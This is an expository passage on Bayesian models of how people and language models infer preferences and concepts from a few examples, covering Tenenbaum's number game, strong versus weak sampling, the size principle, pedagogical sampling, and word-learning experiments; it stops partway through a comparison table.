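# How language models and people infer preferences from a few examples

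## What a few examples can reveal about what someone wants

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from what they have chosen, approved or turned down. Psychologists study how people do this with one another. AI researchers study it because an assistant that acts for someone has to know or guess what that person wants. Much of the theory comes from research on concept learning, or how a learner who has seen a few members of a category decides what else belongs in it. For example, the restaurants that suit a person's taste form a category.

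Suppose a user of an AI assistant has approved three restaurants, all of them vegetarian, cheap and Thai, and asks the assistant to book somewhere new. The city has 100 restaurants. Forty are cheap, 20 are vegetarian, 10 are Thai, and 4 are all three. If the user just likes cheap food, 37 untried places would be suitable. If the user wants food that is cheap, vegetarian and Thai, only one untried place is left. Both rules fit the three approvals, but only the first would allow the assistant to book a cheap burger bar.

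A candidate rule of this kind is a hypothesis, and the number of items it covers is its size, written |h|. "Likes cheap food" has size 40 in this city. Each of the three properties may or may not matter to the user, so there are eight hypotheses that combine them, counting "likes anything". Far more are logically possible, because any list of restaurants that includes the three approved ones could describe the user's taste. There are 2<sup>97</sup> such lists, roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A learner that gave them all equal weight would learn nothing about the fourth restaurant, because every untried restaurant appears on exactly half of the lists and would get a probability of one half.

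Philosophers call this underdetermination. Its best-known modern statement is the "grue" paradox, which may be Nelson Goodman's most famous contribution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014). An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet no one expects the unexamined ones to be blue. Similarly, "likes vegetarian Thai food until Friday and steak afterwards" fits the user's approvals. Swoyer (2003), writing on relativism for the same encyclopedia, argues that the problem affects every kind of inductive inference, from learning a first language to archaeology, and concludes that a learner needs some way to restrict the hypotheses it considers.

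### Bayes' rule and prediction by averaging

A Bayesian learner copes by giving some hypotheses more weight than others from the start and revising the weights as examples come in. Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, sets out the ingredients. The prior, P(h), is how probable the learner takes a hypothesis to be before seeing any examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable the examples X would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, P(h | X), which is how probable the learner takes the hypothesis to be after seeing the examples:

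$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so the numerator, the prior times the likelihood, determines how the hypotheses rank. A hypothesis that scores very low on one factor has to score extremely high on the other to remain plausible. In Griffiths's example, someone looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. Sunny days are more common than rainy ones, and both are more common than forest fires, so sun has the highest prior. But grey clouds are unlikely on a sunny day and about equally likely with rain or a fire, so sun has the lowest likelihood. Rain has the highest posterior because it is the only explanation that does reasonably well on both.

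Back in the city, say the assistant considers five hypotheses, with priors invented for the illustration: 0.30 for cheap food, 0.20 each for vegetarian, Thai and Italian food, and 0.10 for food that is cheap, vegetarian and Thai together. Take the simplest possible likelihood, which is 1 if a hypothesis covers all three approved restaurants and 0 if it does not. Italian food drops out. The other four keep their proportions, and dividing by their total of 0.80 gives posteriors of 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. The approvals have eliminated one hypothesis and left the relative standing of the rest untouched. (This likelihood belongs to weak sampling, in which someone picks the restaurants without regard to the user's taste and the user then says yes or no; under strong sampling, where the examples come from among the places the user likes, the size of each hypothesis matters too.)

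The assistant does not have to settle on one hypothesis before it books a table. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, computes the probability that a new item y falls under a concept C by averaging over all the hypotheses:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h} P(y \in C \mid h)\,P(h \mid X)$$

The first factor in the sum is 1 if the hypothesis covers the new item and 0 otherwise, so the prediction is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that cover it. The teaching text *The Number Game & the Size Principle* compares this to a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its posterior probability.

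| Possible fourth restaurant | Surviving hypotheses that cover it | Probability that the user likes it |
|---|---|---|
| The last cheap vegetarian Thai place | all four | 1.00 |
| A cheap vegetarian Indian canteen | cheap; vegetarian | 0.625 |
| A cheap burger bar | cheap | 0.375 |
| An expensive Thai seafood restaurant | Thai | 0.25 |

The canteen is a better bet than any single hypothesis would suggest, because two different reasons for approving the first three places also apply to it. An assistant that treated the most probable hypothesis, "likes cheap food", as settled would book the burger bar with full confidence, although the averaged probability is well under one half. The probability in the first row is 1 only because the list of hypotheses is short. Adding "likes only the three places already approved" would lower it.

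Griffiths explains that Bayesian models describe the problem a learner faces and its ideal solution, but leave open how the learner reaches it, so using them doesn't require believing that people multiply probabilities in their heads. Critics object that modellers can choose priors to suit the data. The usual reply is to measure priors from the environment, or to treat a proposed prior as a theory and test it in further experiments. That reply is only as good as the measurements, but even a sceptic can use the model to separate the possible reasons why a person and a language model expect different things after seeing the same examples. They may have started from different priors or made different assumptions about where the examples came from, or one may have averaged over the possible rules while the other used only the most probable one.

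### The number game

Restaurants are hard to use in experiments because no one can list everything a diner might care about. Numbers are easier to control, and people know a lot about them. In Tenenbaum's number game, participants hear about short computer programs that return "yes" or "no" for a number according to a simple concept, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". They see one or more numbers picked at random from those a program accepts, then judge which others it would accept.

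Tenenbaum ran the game with eight people, who rated the probability of a "yes" for each of 30 test numbers on every trial. Trials with a single example, such as 16 or 60, came first so that the longer sets wouldn't influence them. The remaining trials showed four examples. Some sets, like 16, 8, 2 and 64, fit a simple rule, while others, like 16, 23, 19 and 20, fit no simple rule but were close together. The examples in a trial never logically determine the answer. "Powers of two" is the obvious reading of 16, 8, 2 and 64, but "even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 32" also fit.

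The matching Bayesian model needs an explicit list of hypotheses. Tenenbaum's list has 5,083, made up of all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100 and 33 mathematical hypotheses, such as even numbers, squares and multiples of ten. For his published predictions, he gave half of the prior probability to each group, so the average mathematical hypothesis starts with about 150 times the weight of the average interval.

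The Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, lets readers follow the averaging by hand. After the single example 16, and assuming strong sampling, the posterior is 0.33 for powers of 4, 0.16 for powers of 2, 0.10 for squares, 0.10 for numbers ending in 6, 0.08 for multiples of 8, 0.04 for multiples of 4 and 0.02 for even numbers. The number 4 fits the rules for powers of 4, powers of 2, squares, multiples of 4 and even numbers, whose probabilities add up to 0.65. Less probable hypotheses not listed here bring the prediction for 4 to 0.67. The number 2 fits only two of the listed rules, powers of 2 and even numbers, and its prediction is 0.19.

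Later studies changed the format slightly. In *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (2016), Bigelow and Piantadosi asked for a yes or no instead of a rating and published 272,700 responses. The share of people who say yes to a number then serves as its probability. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) words the question differently, asking whether the unknown program is likely to generate a given number next.

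The yes-or-no format also suits a language model. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 example sets from the public dataset. For each set, they asked about every number from 1 to 100. They ran the procedure ten times, for a total of 255,000 questions, and averaged the answers. This gives a probability of "yes" for each number, the same kind of curve that a group of people produces, which can be compared with the Bayesian prediction.

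### Two ways a language model can learn from examples

In that experiment the examples were in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes this in-context learning as the ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt, even one that never appeared in training, with no update to the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. How models do this is still largely unknown. In the restaurant case, the assistant's prompt contains the user's three approvals followed by the new request, and the model's answer depends on both. The approvals have no effect on a later conversation that leaves them out. The number of examples is also limited, because each model accepts only a certain length of text (*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

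Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer assembles examples of the wanted output, and a training program measures how far the model's own output is from them, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. The changes remain when the examples are gone, and they affect every conversation with that copy of the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with learning from examples in the prompt. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts for 200 to 1,000 steps, and placed the same documents, or a large part of them, in the prompt of a model without that training. They point out that fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well. No one person will supply that many, so developers tend to pool the judgements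 of many people.

In loose Bayesian terms, the examples in a prompt act as the data X, while fine-tuning changes the prior the model starts its next conversation with.

### From restaurants to values

Value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour and feedback instead of being given a written objective, poses the same inference problem on a larger scale. The argument for this approach is that written objectives leave things out. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to cure cancer, and observes that nothing in the goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Programmers cannot write a definition of a cat that works on video either, but they can train a recognizer on labelled pictures. Soares asks whether values could be learned in a similar way.

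Labelled examples are consistent with more than one set of values, just as three approvals are consistent with more than one taste in food. Soares retells an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Soares thinks a system that learns values should notice when its examples leave this kind of ambiguity and ask its operators about it, without wasting their time on irrelevant details such as wind patterns. He suggests looking for a method in, among other places, the study of how people learn concepts from sparse data, which is where the number game comes from.

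Work on value learning varies widely in ambition. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it, tries to recover a reward function, a numerical score of how good outcomes are, from an expert's behaviour. At the most ambitious end, the forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a function that captures everything humans care about, so that a system could pursue it better than people can themselves. Both approaches must infer what people want from what they do, which also depends on what they believe. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing beforehand that Ben hates anchovies would make the second explanation more likely. Interpreting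 every choice correctly would still not be enough, because most of what people value never shows in their choices. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom but has never made a choice that shows it, and calls the task of predicting such values the value generalization problem.

People also volunteer little feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 38,992, just under 4%, contain any feedback from the user. Feedback buttons are rarely used either. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, which they attribute to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) attributes the low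 share of positive feedback, only 1.25% of user messages, to satisfied users often just leaving. But a user who gives up in annoyance may also leave without comment, so silence is hard to interpret. Written feedback is often as terse as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural", two examples that Sharma and colleagues quote. In response to a restaurant suggestion, "wrong" could refer to the price, the food, the location or the opening hours.

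## How the choice of examples changes what they mean

The assistant in the restaurant example gave the same likelihood to every rule that fit the three approvals. That is correct if the assistant suggested places at random and the user said yes to these three. Suppose instead that the user named three favourites unprompted, and all three were cheap, vegetarian and Thai. Someone who just likes cheap food could have named any of 40 places. Three random picks from those 40, allowing repeats, would all be among the four vegetarian Thai ones about once in a thousand tries. The same three restaurants are therefore much better evidence of a narrow taste when the user picks them than when the assistant suggests them at random.

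### Strong and weak sampling

Under weak sampling, each of the N items comes up with probability 1/N, and the rule decides only the label. A positive example therefore has likelihood 1/N under every hypothesis that covers it and 0 under the others. (The restaurant calculation used 1 instead of 1/N, which makes no difference because the constant cancels out of Bayes' rule.)

Under strong sampling, if each item that the true rule covers is equally likely to turn up, an example has probability 1/|h|. Every hypothesis has the same total probability to spread over its items, so a small one gives more to each. For n independent examples, the shares multiply:

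$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} & \text{if } h \text{ covers all } n \text{ examples} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing the posterior of one hypothesis by the posterior of another gives the odds between them. When both fit all the examples,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid X)}{P(h_2 \mid X)} = \left(\frac{|h_2|}{|h_1|}\right)^{n} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Under strong sampling, where examples are drawn from the true hypothesis, each example that fits both a smaller and a larger hypothesis raises the odds of the smaller one. These odds grow exponentially with the number of examples, which is known as the size principle. Under weak sampling, where examples are chosen independently of the true hypothesis, examples that fit both are equally likely under both, so the odds stay at their prior value.

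Suppose the examples in the number game are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the only hypotheses are "powers of two" and "even numbers", with equal priors. Seven numbers from 1 to 100 are powers of two, counting 1, and 50 are even. Under strong sampling, the odds in favour of powers of two are 50/7, or about 7 to 1, after the first example, 51 to 1 after the second, 364 to 1 after the third and about 2,600 to 1 after the fourth. After all four examples, the probability that 10, which is even but not a power of two, fits the rule is about 0.0004 under strong sampling, compared with one half under weak sampling.

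All the examples so far fit "even numbers". The evidence against it is the absence of other even numbers, such as 10 or 38, which a program that accepts every even number would sooner or later produce. Four random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Psychologists call this a suspicious coincidence. The odds favoring "powers of two" over "even numbers" are lower than 4,800 to 1 because "powers of two" also includes 1, and four draws from the seven powers would miss it only 54% of the time. The formula allows the same number to come up twice. If the program never repeated a number, the odds after four examples would be 6,580 to 1.

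The change is just as large for the restaurants. With the same priors as before, and three approvals that came from the places the user likes, the predictions are:

| Possible fourth restaurant | Weak sampling | Strong sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The last cheap vegetarian Thai place | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A cheap vegetarian Indian canteen | 0.625 | 0.017 |
| A cheap burger bar | 0.375 | 0.003 |
| An expensive Thai seafood restaurant | 0.25 | 0.11 |

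The rule "cheap, vegetarian and Thai" has the lowest prior, 0.10, but ends with a posterior of 0.87. The canteen drops below the seafood restaurant because the two rules that fit the canteen cover 40 and 20 places, while "Thai", which fits the seafood restaurant, covers only 10.

The right sampling assumption depends on how the examples were chosen. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum considers weak sampling the natural model when the learner or some random process picks the items and a teacher labels them. An assistant that proposes restaurants and records the user's answers fits this model, while one that reads a list of favourites is closer to strong sampling. A choice from a fixed menu needs a different likelihood, because the menu limits what the user could have picked. People seem to respond to these differences. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle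 in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often, though not consistently, when told explicitly about strong sampling.

### From Shepard's law to the size principle

The theory grew out of a simpler question, how far to generalize from a single example. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that if one item has some property, the probability that people expect another item to share it falls exponentially with the distance between the two in a psychological space, a map on which similar things lie close together. He derived this law from a Bayesian argument. The property holds throughout some region of the map, but the learner doesn't know where the region begins and ends. The further away the second item is, the fewer of the candidate regions contain both items.

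Shepard's learner assumed weak sampling, as did the one that David Haussler, Tom Mitchell and others developed independently in machine learning. Tenenbaum showed in 1999 that this assumption causes a problem when someone learns the healthy range of cholesterol from the levels of a few healthy patients. Under weak sampling, the learner judges a new level only by its distance from the nearest healthy patient's, no matter how many patients there are or how widely their levels vary. As a result, the learner never converges on the true range, even after 50 examples.

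Strong sampling brings both factors back in. For a single measurement, and a prior that favours no particular scale, the probability that a new level is healthy works out as

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}$$

where r is the range that the n examples span and d is how far the new level lies outside it. If two healthy patients are 10 units apart, a level 5 units beyond them is healthy with probability 0.67. With six patients in the same range, the probability falls to 0.13, because a wider healthy range would probably have produced someone further out by now. If the six span 20 units instead, it is 0.33.

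Weak sampling was one of two older approaches that Tenenbaum set out to replace. The other always picks the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. It does well with many examples but is far too cautious with few. For example, after seeing two healthy patients with levels of 180 and 190, it would call 191 unhealthy. Averaging over hypotheses with size-based likelihoods behaves like weak sampling when there are few examples and more like the smallest-hypothesis rule as examples accumulate. People in Tenenbaum's experiment behaved in roughly the same way.

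How quickly this happens depends on the other hypotheses. In the number game, the next obvious rule after "powers of two" covers seven times as many numbers. Tenenbaum contrasts this with the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit many intervals of nearly equal size. The interval from 16 to 23 covers eight numbers and the one from 15 to 23 covers nine, so four examples favour the smaller by only (9/8)<sup>4</sup>, or 1.6 to 1. The posterior stays spread over many overlapping intervals, so the predictions fade gradually with distance from the examples. The same arithmetic thus produces both rule-like and similarity-like judgements, which many psychologists had attributed to separate mental systems.

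In 2001, Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths turned this into a general theory of generalization. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), describe the theory as extending Shepard's Bayesian argument to several examples and to things that don't fit naturally on a map. A hypothesis can be any set of items, such as a range of cholesterol levels, the multiples of ten, or the things that share a feature. Including shared features connects the theory to a long-running dispute about similarity. Shepard treated similarity as distance and Amos Tversky treated it as matching features, and Poth, a philosopher, describes the two accounts as classic opponents. In the Bayesian version, both kinds of similarity depend on which hypotheses include both of the items being compared.

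The sampling assumption also affects what anyone can learn from positive examples alone. Children mostly hear sentences that people say, and are seldom told which sentences people don't say. Navarro and colleagues note that, under weak sampling, positive examples can't teach some kinds of complex structure, while a learner who assumes strong sampling can learn much more. But they also point out that if only some people assume strong sampling, that assumption is a poor explanation for something everyone learns, like a language.

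### Between strong and weak sampling

Real examples are rarely independent draws. Navarro and colleagues illustrate this with someone who wants to know how strong beer is and tries a Victoria Bitter (4.6% alcohol), another Victoria Bitter, a Tooheys New (4.6%) and a Coopers Pale Ale (4.5%). If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer contains between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second bottle repeats the first, two of the brands are lagers, and all three are Australian and often sold in the same bars. A more careful drinker would count them as one or two independent draws and would not be astonished by Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol.

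Their model gives each example a probability θ of being a strong draw. Otherwise it is a weak one. The likelihood of a single example that fits is then

$$P(x \mid h, \theta) = \frac{1-\theta}{N} + \frac{\theta}{|h|}$$

and 0 if the example does not fit. Setting θ to 0 gives weak sampling, and setting it to 1 gives strong sampling. In the number game with θ = 0.2, each example has likelihood 0.8/100 + 0.2/7 = 0.0366 under "powers of two" and 0.8/100 + 0.2/50 = 0.012 under "even numbers". The ratio is 3.05 per example, and four examples bring the odds to about 86 to 1.

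| θ | Odds for powers of two after one example | After four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 to 1 | 86 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 to 1 | 674 to 1 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 7.1 to 1 | 2,603 to 1 |

With any θ above 0, the learner eventually favors the narrow rule, and a higher θ means it needs fewer examples. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 for the narrow rule takes four examples under strong sampling, seven at θ = 0.2 and 61 at θ = 0.01.

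θ measures how informative the learner takes the examples to be. It describes the learner's assumptions, which may or may not match how the examples really came about. Navarro and colleagues connect it with conservatism, the old finding that people revise their beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule seems to require, and suggest that such caution makes sense in a world full of repeated and related observations. Most people in their two experiments behaved as if θ lay somewhere between the extremes, with large differences from one person to the next.

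They also offer a simpler reading, which counts n examples as only θn genuine draws, and call it a sensible first approximation in many cases. It is a poor approximation here, because at θ = 0.2 four examples would count as 0.8 of a draw, giving odds of about 5 to 1 instead of 86 to 1. The results differ because the full formula also treats each example as evidence about its own origin. Few numbers picked at random from 1 to 100 are powers of two, so if the rule is powers of two, each example has a 0.78 probability of being a genuine draw, up from θ = 0.2. The simpler version is therefore better for modeling a learner that discounts repeated examples outright.

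A low θ does not always make a visible difference. In another of Navarro and colleagues' illustrations, a learner hears that Singapore and Cairns lie in the tropics and guesses whether Brisbane does too. Of ten candidate bands of latitude, five include the first two cities, and four of those also include Brisbane. With equal priors, the learner gives Brisbane an 80% chance of being in the tropics under weak sampling, 77% at θ = 0.33 and 75% under strong sampling. The sampling assumption matters little here because the bands are similar in size and there are only two examples.

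The effect of a prior can also look like the effect of a sampling assumption. Navarro and colleagues show that, for any single set of examples, a higher θ has much the same effect as a prior that favours small regions. In the number game, a learner who assumes weak sampling and starts with odds of 86 to 1 in favour of powers of two still has those odds after four examples. A learner with equal priors and θ = 0.2 reaches the same odds after four examples, but is only at 3 to 1 after one. An experiment to find out what a person or a language model assumes about sampling therefore has to vary the number of examples.

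### Examples that someone chose in order to teach

So far the examples have come from some more or less random process. A teacher picks them for a purpose. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this pedagogical sampling with two linked equations. The teacher, who knows the rule h, prefers examples d that would lead the learner to it:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

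The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The exponent α controls how selective the teacher is. At 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit, and as α grows, the teacher comes to use only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, so the teacher picks examples in proportion to how well they work.

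Each equation depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the examples are random, work out which examples a teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeat until the answers stop changing. The equations describe the end result of this reasoning, and Shafto and colleagues note that people may reach it by a shorter route. There can be more than one solution, and the random process assumed at the start determines which one this method finds.

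The online textbook chapter *Inference about inference* describes two weighted dice, each with a red, a green and a blue side. Die A lands on green 20% of the time and on blue 80%, and never on red. Die B lands on red 10% of the time, green 30% and blue 60%. A teacher picks one die and can show a learner only one of its sides. The learner sees green and has to guess which die it is.

A learner who assumes strong sampling treats green as the result of a roll. Die B lands on green 30% of the time and die A 20%, so the probability of B is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60%. If a teacher wants to convey B to that learner, showing red would make the learner certain of B, while green would produce a 60% belief in B and blue a 43% belief. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these numbers shows red 49% of the time, green 30% and blue 21%. A teacher with A can't show red and picks green 41% of the time and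 blue 59%. After seeing green, a learner who knows how the teacher chooses gives B a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.41), or about 42%. If teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other until nothing changes, this probability settles at about 31%. Green therefore favors B when it comes from a roll but A when a teacher chooses it, because a teacher conveying B would probably have shown red.

Shafto and colleagues also analyze a game in which the rule is an unbroken segment of a line. A line with three positions has six possible segments, and the teacher marks two positions as inside or outside the segment. To teach the whole line, the teacher can mark the first two positions, the last two or the two ends. If the learner assumes the positions were chosen at random, either of the first two pairs leaves a shorter segment as likely as the whole line, but the two ends rule out every shorter segment.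 The teacher therefore marks the ends half the time, compared with a third by chance. When the rule is a rectangle on a board, by the same reasoning the teacher should place positive examples in opposite corners and negative ones just outside the edge. Most people who played the teacher did so.

A learner can infer as much from two well-chosen examples as from many random ones. In the cholesterol case, a learner who saw two healthy levels 10 units apart gave a level 5 units outside that range a 0.67 probability of being healthy. If a teacher had picked those two levels to mark the limits, the learner could have ruled out anything beyond them. Similarly, a user who wanted to convey "anything cheap" to a booking assistant would probably name a burger bar, a noodle stall and a canteen rather than three vegetarian Thai places.

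This relies on the teacher and learner having similar ideas about which rules are possible. A teacher who misjudges which rules the learner is considering may leave out the one example the learner needs. Partly to make their model less sensitive to such differences, Shafto and colleagues chose a teacher who favours the best examples but doesn't always choose them. A learner can also be wrong to think that someone is teaching, and how much that mistake matters for an AI system depends on what the system does next.

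### Which rules go on the list

The odds of 2,600 to 1 compare only two rules that someone chose to consider. The rule "powers of two except 32" covers six numbers instead of seven, so with equal priors it beats the full set by (7/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 1.9 to 1. A rule that covers only the four examples beats the full set by 9.4 to 1. Keeping or dropping each of the three powers of two that have not appeared gives eight possible rules. If the learner gives all eight the same prior, "powers of two" gets a posterior of just 3.6%, and 4, which people accept without hesitation, gets a probability of 31%. When the list of rules is unrestricted, strong sampling makes the learner more reluctant to generalize than weak sampling does, because it always favours the rule that covers only the examples.

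So the size principle can't explain generalization on its own. Strange rules that cover only a few numbers must also have a low prior or be left off the list of possible rules, so the complaint about convenient priors applies to the list as well. Even a decision as small as not counting 1 as a power of two matters, because the rule then covers six numbers and the odds after four examples nearly double, to about 4,800 to 1.

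Tenenbaum tried to make the choice less arbitrary. He took the two kinds of rule on his list, mathematical properties and intervals, from a statistical analysis of how similar people judge the digits 0 to 9 to be. The method was impractical for all the numbers up to 100, so he extended the list by analogy, and he fitted the balance between the two kinds of rule as a free parameter. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum built the list with an unsupervised method, which needs no labelled examples. They also added a version of the Bayesian Occam's razor, which weighs the prior against the likelihood. A rule with many exceptions may fit the examples more tightly, but it has a lower prior because it is more complex.

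These replies reduce the modeller's freedom without removing it. I think the more useful defence is that part of the theory holds even when the list of rules changes, since fit alone would be weak support. Under strong sampling, the odds between two rules depend only on their sizes and priors, whatever other rules the learner considers. The prediction that a narrow rule gains on a broader one with every further example also holds whatever their priors. Under pedagogical sampling, however, adding a third rule can change the odds between the first two, because what a teacher shows depends on every rule the learner might confuse with the right one.

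### How large is an open-ended category?

The formula can't be used without a value for |h|, the number of items a hypothesis covers. The even numbers up to 100 are easy to count, but it is much less clear how many items fall under "dogs", "polite replies" or "food for a rainy evening".

Often one category lies inside another, and then the learner needs to know only what fraction of the larger one the smaller one makes up. An assistant that can estimate that one in ten cheap restaurants is vegetarian and Thai doesn't need to know how many cheap restaurants exist. For measurements such as cholesterol levels, Tenenbaum replaces the count with a length or, for two measurements, an area.

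The length of a range, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose four approved dishes all cost between 10 and 20 dollars, and the learner compares that range with one from 10 to 40 dollars. In dollars, the second range is three times as long, so the odds from four examples are 81 to 1 in favour of the narrow range. If the learner measures prices in doublings, the second range is only twice as long, and the odds are 16 to 1. Mathematics alone cannot determine which scale is right, because each reflects a different assumption about which prices are common.

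Frequencies raise the same problem. The 1/|h| formula treats all the items under a rule as equally likely to appear, but diners visit some restaurants far more than others. If the 40 cheap places serve 80% of the city's restaurant meals and the four vegetarian Thai ones among them serve 2%, the broad rule is 40 times as large as the narrow one when measured by meals, not ten times. Three approvals then favour the narrow rule by 64,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, before accounting for priors. A modeller can correct for this by replacing the count with how often each item turns up. Shafto and colleagues do something similar for categories with typical and less typical members, where strong sampling means drawing from a bell curve. But the modeller may not have data about what people encounter. For an open-ended taste, the size of a rule is therefore another assumption to test, along with the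 prior and the sampling process.

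## How people generalize numbers, words, tastes and moral rules

If people assume strong sampling, they should generalize more narrowly from several similar examples than from one. Psychologists have found some version of this narrowing in judgements about numbers, new words, other people's tastes and moral rules, but the effect is less reliable than the first experiments suggested.

### From one number to four

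The number game shows the narrowing most clearly. After seeing only 16, the eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings. They gave slightly higher ratings to numbers that were arithmetically similar to 16 or close to it in size, so 8 scored higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and other numbers close to 0, with few exceptions. After they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond them.

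Tenenbaum compared these ratings with three models. The full Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version with weak sampling accounted for 74% and did well only after a single example. A model that always picks the smallest rule that fits the examples accounted for 47% and did well only on sets like the powers of two.

Eight people is a small sample, and the 91% partly reflects the model's two adjustable settings. The differences between the models are more informative than the 91%, because each of the two simpler models is the full model with one part changed.

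Bigelow and Piantadosi later collected far more data, from 606 people and 255 sets of examples. Each person gave about 450 yes-or-no answers, which averages only about 11 answers for each number from 1 to 100 in each set. If half of all people would accept a certain number, the share in a group of 11 could easily be 35% or 65%. The dataset is therefore better for comparing models across many sets than for estimating how people judge any one number.

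### One Dalmatian or three

The number game is an easy case because most people learned the same rules about numbers at school. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) looked for the same narrowing in word learning. They asked 22 students to help a puppet who speaks a different language. The students saw one or three pictures with a made-up name, such as "fep", and clicked on the other feps among 24 pictures. On the animal trials, the single example was a Dalmatian, and the sets of three were three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals. Other trials used peppers and trucks, and the results average over all of these.

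After seeing one Dalmatian, the students chose 76% of the dogs of other breeds. After three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. They chose about 95% of the other Dalmatians in both cases, so they had not simply become more cautious. After three different dogs, they chose 91% of the other dogs, more than after one Dalmatian. After three different animals, they chose 87% of the animals that weren't dogs.

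Two older theories of word learning have trouble explaining the drop from 76% to 16%. In one, learners rule out meanings that don't fit the examples, but three Dalmatians rule out no more meanings than one does. In the other, learners track how often a word occurs with certain features, but "fep" has occurred with both dog features and Dalmatian features every time, so neither meaning has an advantage. The Bayesian model does much better. In a word-learning task of the same design, Tenenbaum found that it accounted for 98% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83% for the weak-sampling version.

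We can roughly estimate how strong the narrowing is by assuming that "fep" means either "dog" or "Dalmatian" and treating the 76% and the 16% as the probability of "dog". The odds in favour of "dog" then fall from about 3.2 to 1 after one example to 0.19 to 1 after three, a factor of about 17, or about 4 for each additional example. Under pure strong sampling, this would mean that there are only four times as many dogs as Dalmatians. So either people measure the size of a category by something other than the number of its members, or they treat the examples as less informative than independent draws.

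Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds, using real toys. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 36 children, those who saw one example applied the new word to 40% of the toys from the same broad category, such as other dogs. Those who saw three similar examples applied it to 6%. The experimenter named the single toy three times, so the difference must have come from the number of toys and not from how often the children heard the word. The children also extended the word from one example much less readily than the adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from experience that a new noun usually names something like "dog" and seldom something like "Dalmatian". In Bayesian terms, adults and children start from different priors, but both narrow the word's meaning after seeing several similar examples.

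### The dispute over presentation

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler explanation, in which people don't reason about sampling. People who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them, notice shared features such as the spots, and remember those features when they choose. If this is right, the effect should weaken when the examples appear one after another.

Spencer and colleagues tested this with 58 adults. When the pictures appeared side by side, they found the same narrowing as Xu and Tenenbaum. When each picture appeared alone for one second, people instead generalized more widely from three examples than from one. Showing six examples in a single place did not restore the narrowing. The table gives the percentage of items that people chose from the same broad category, such as other breeds of dog.

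| Experiment | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | 40% | 6% |
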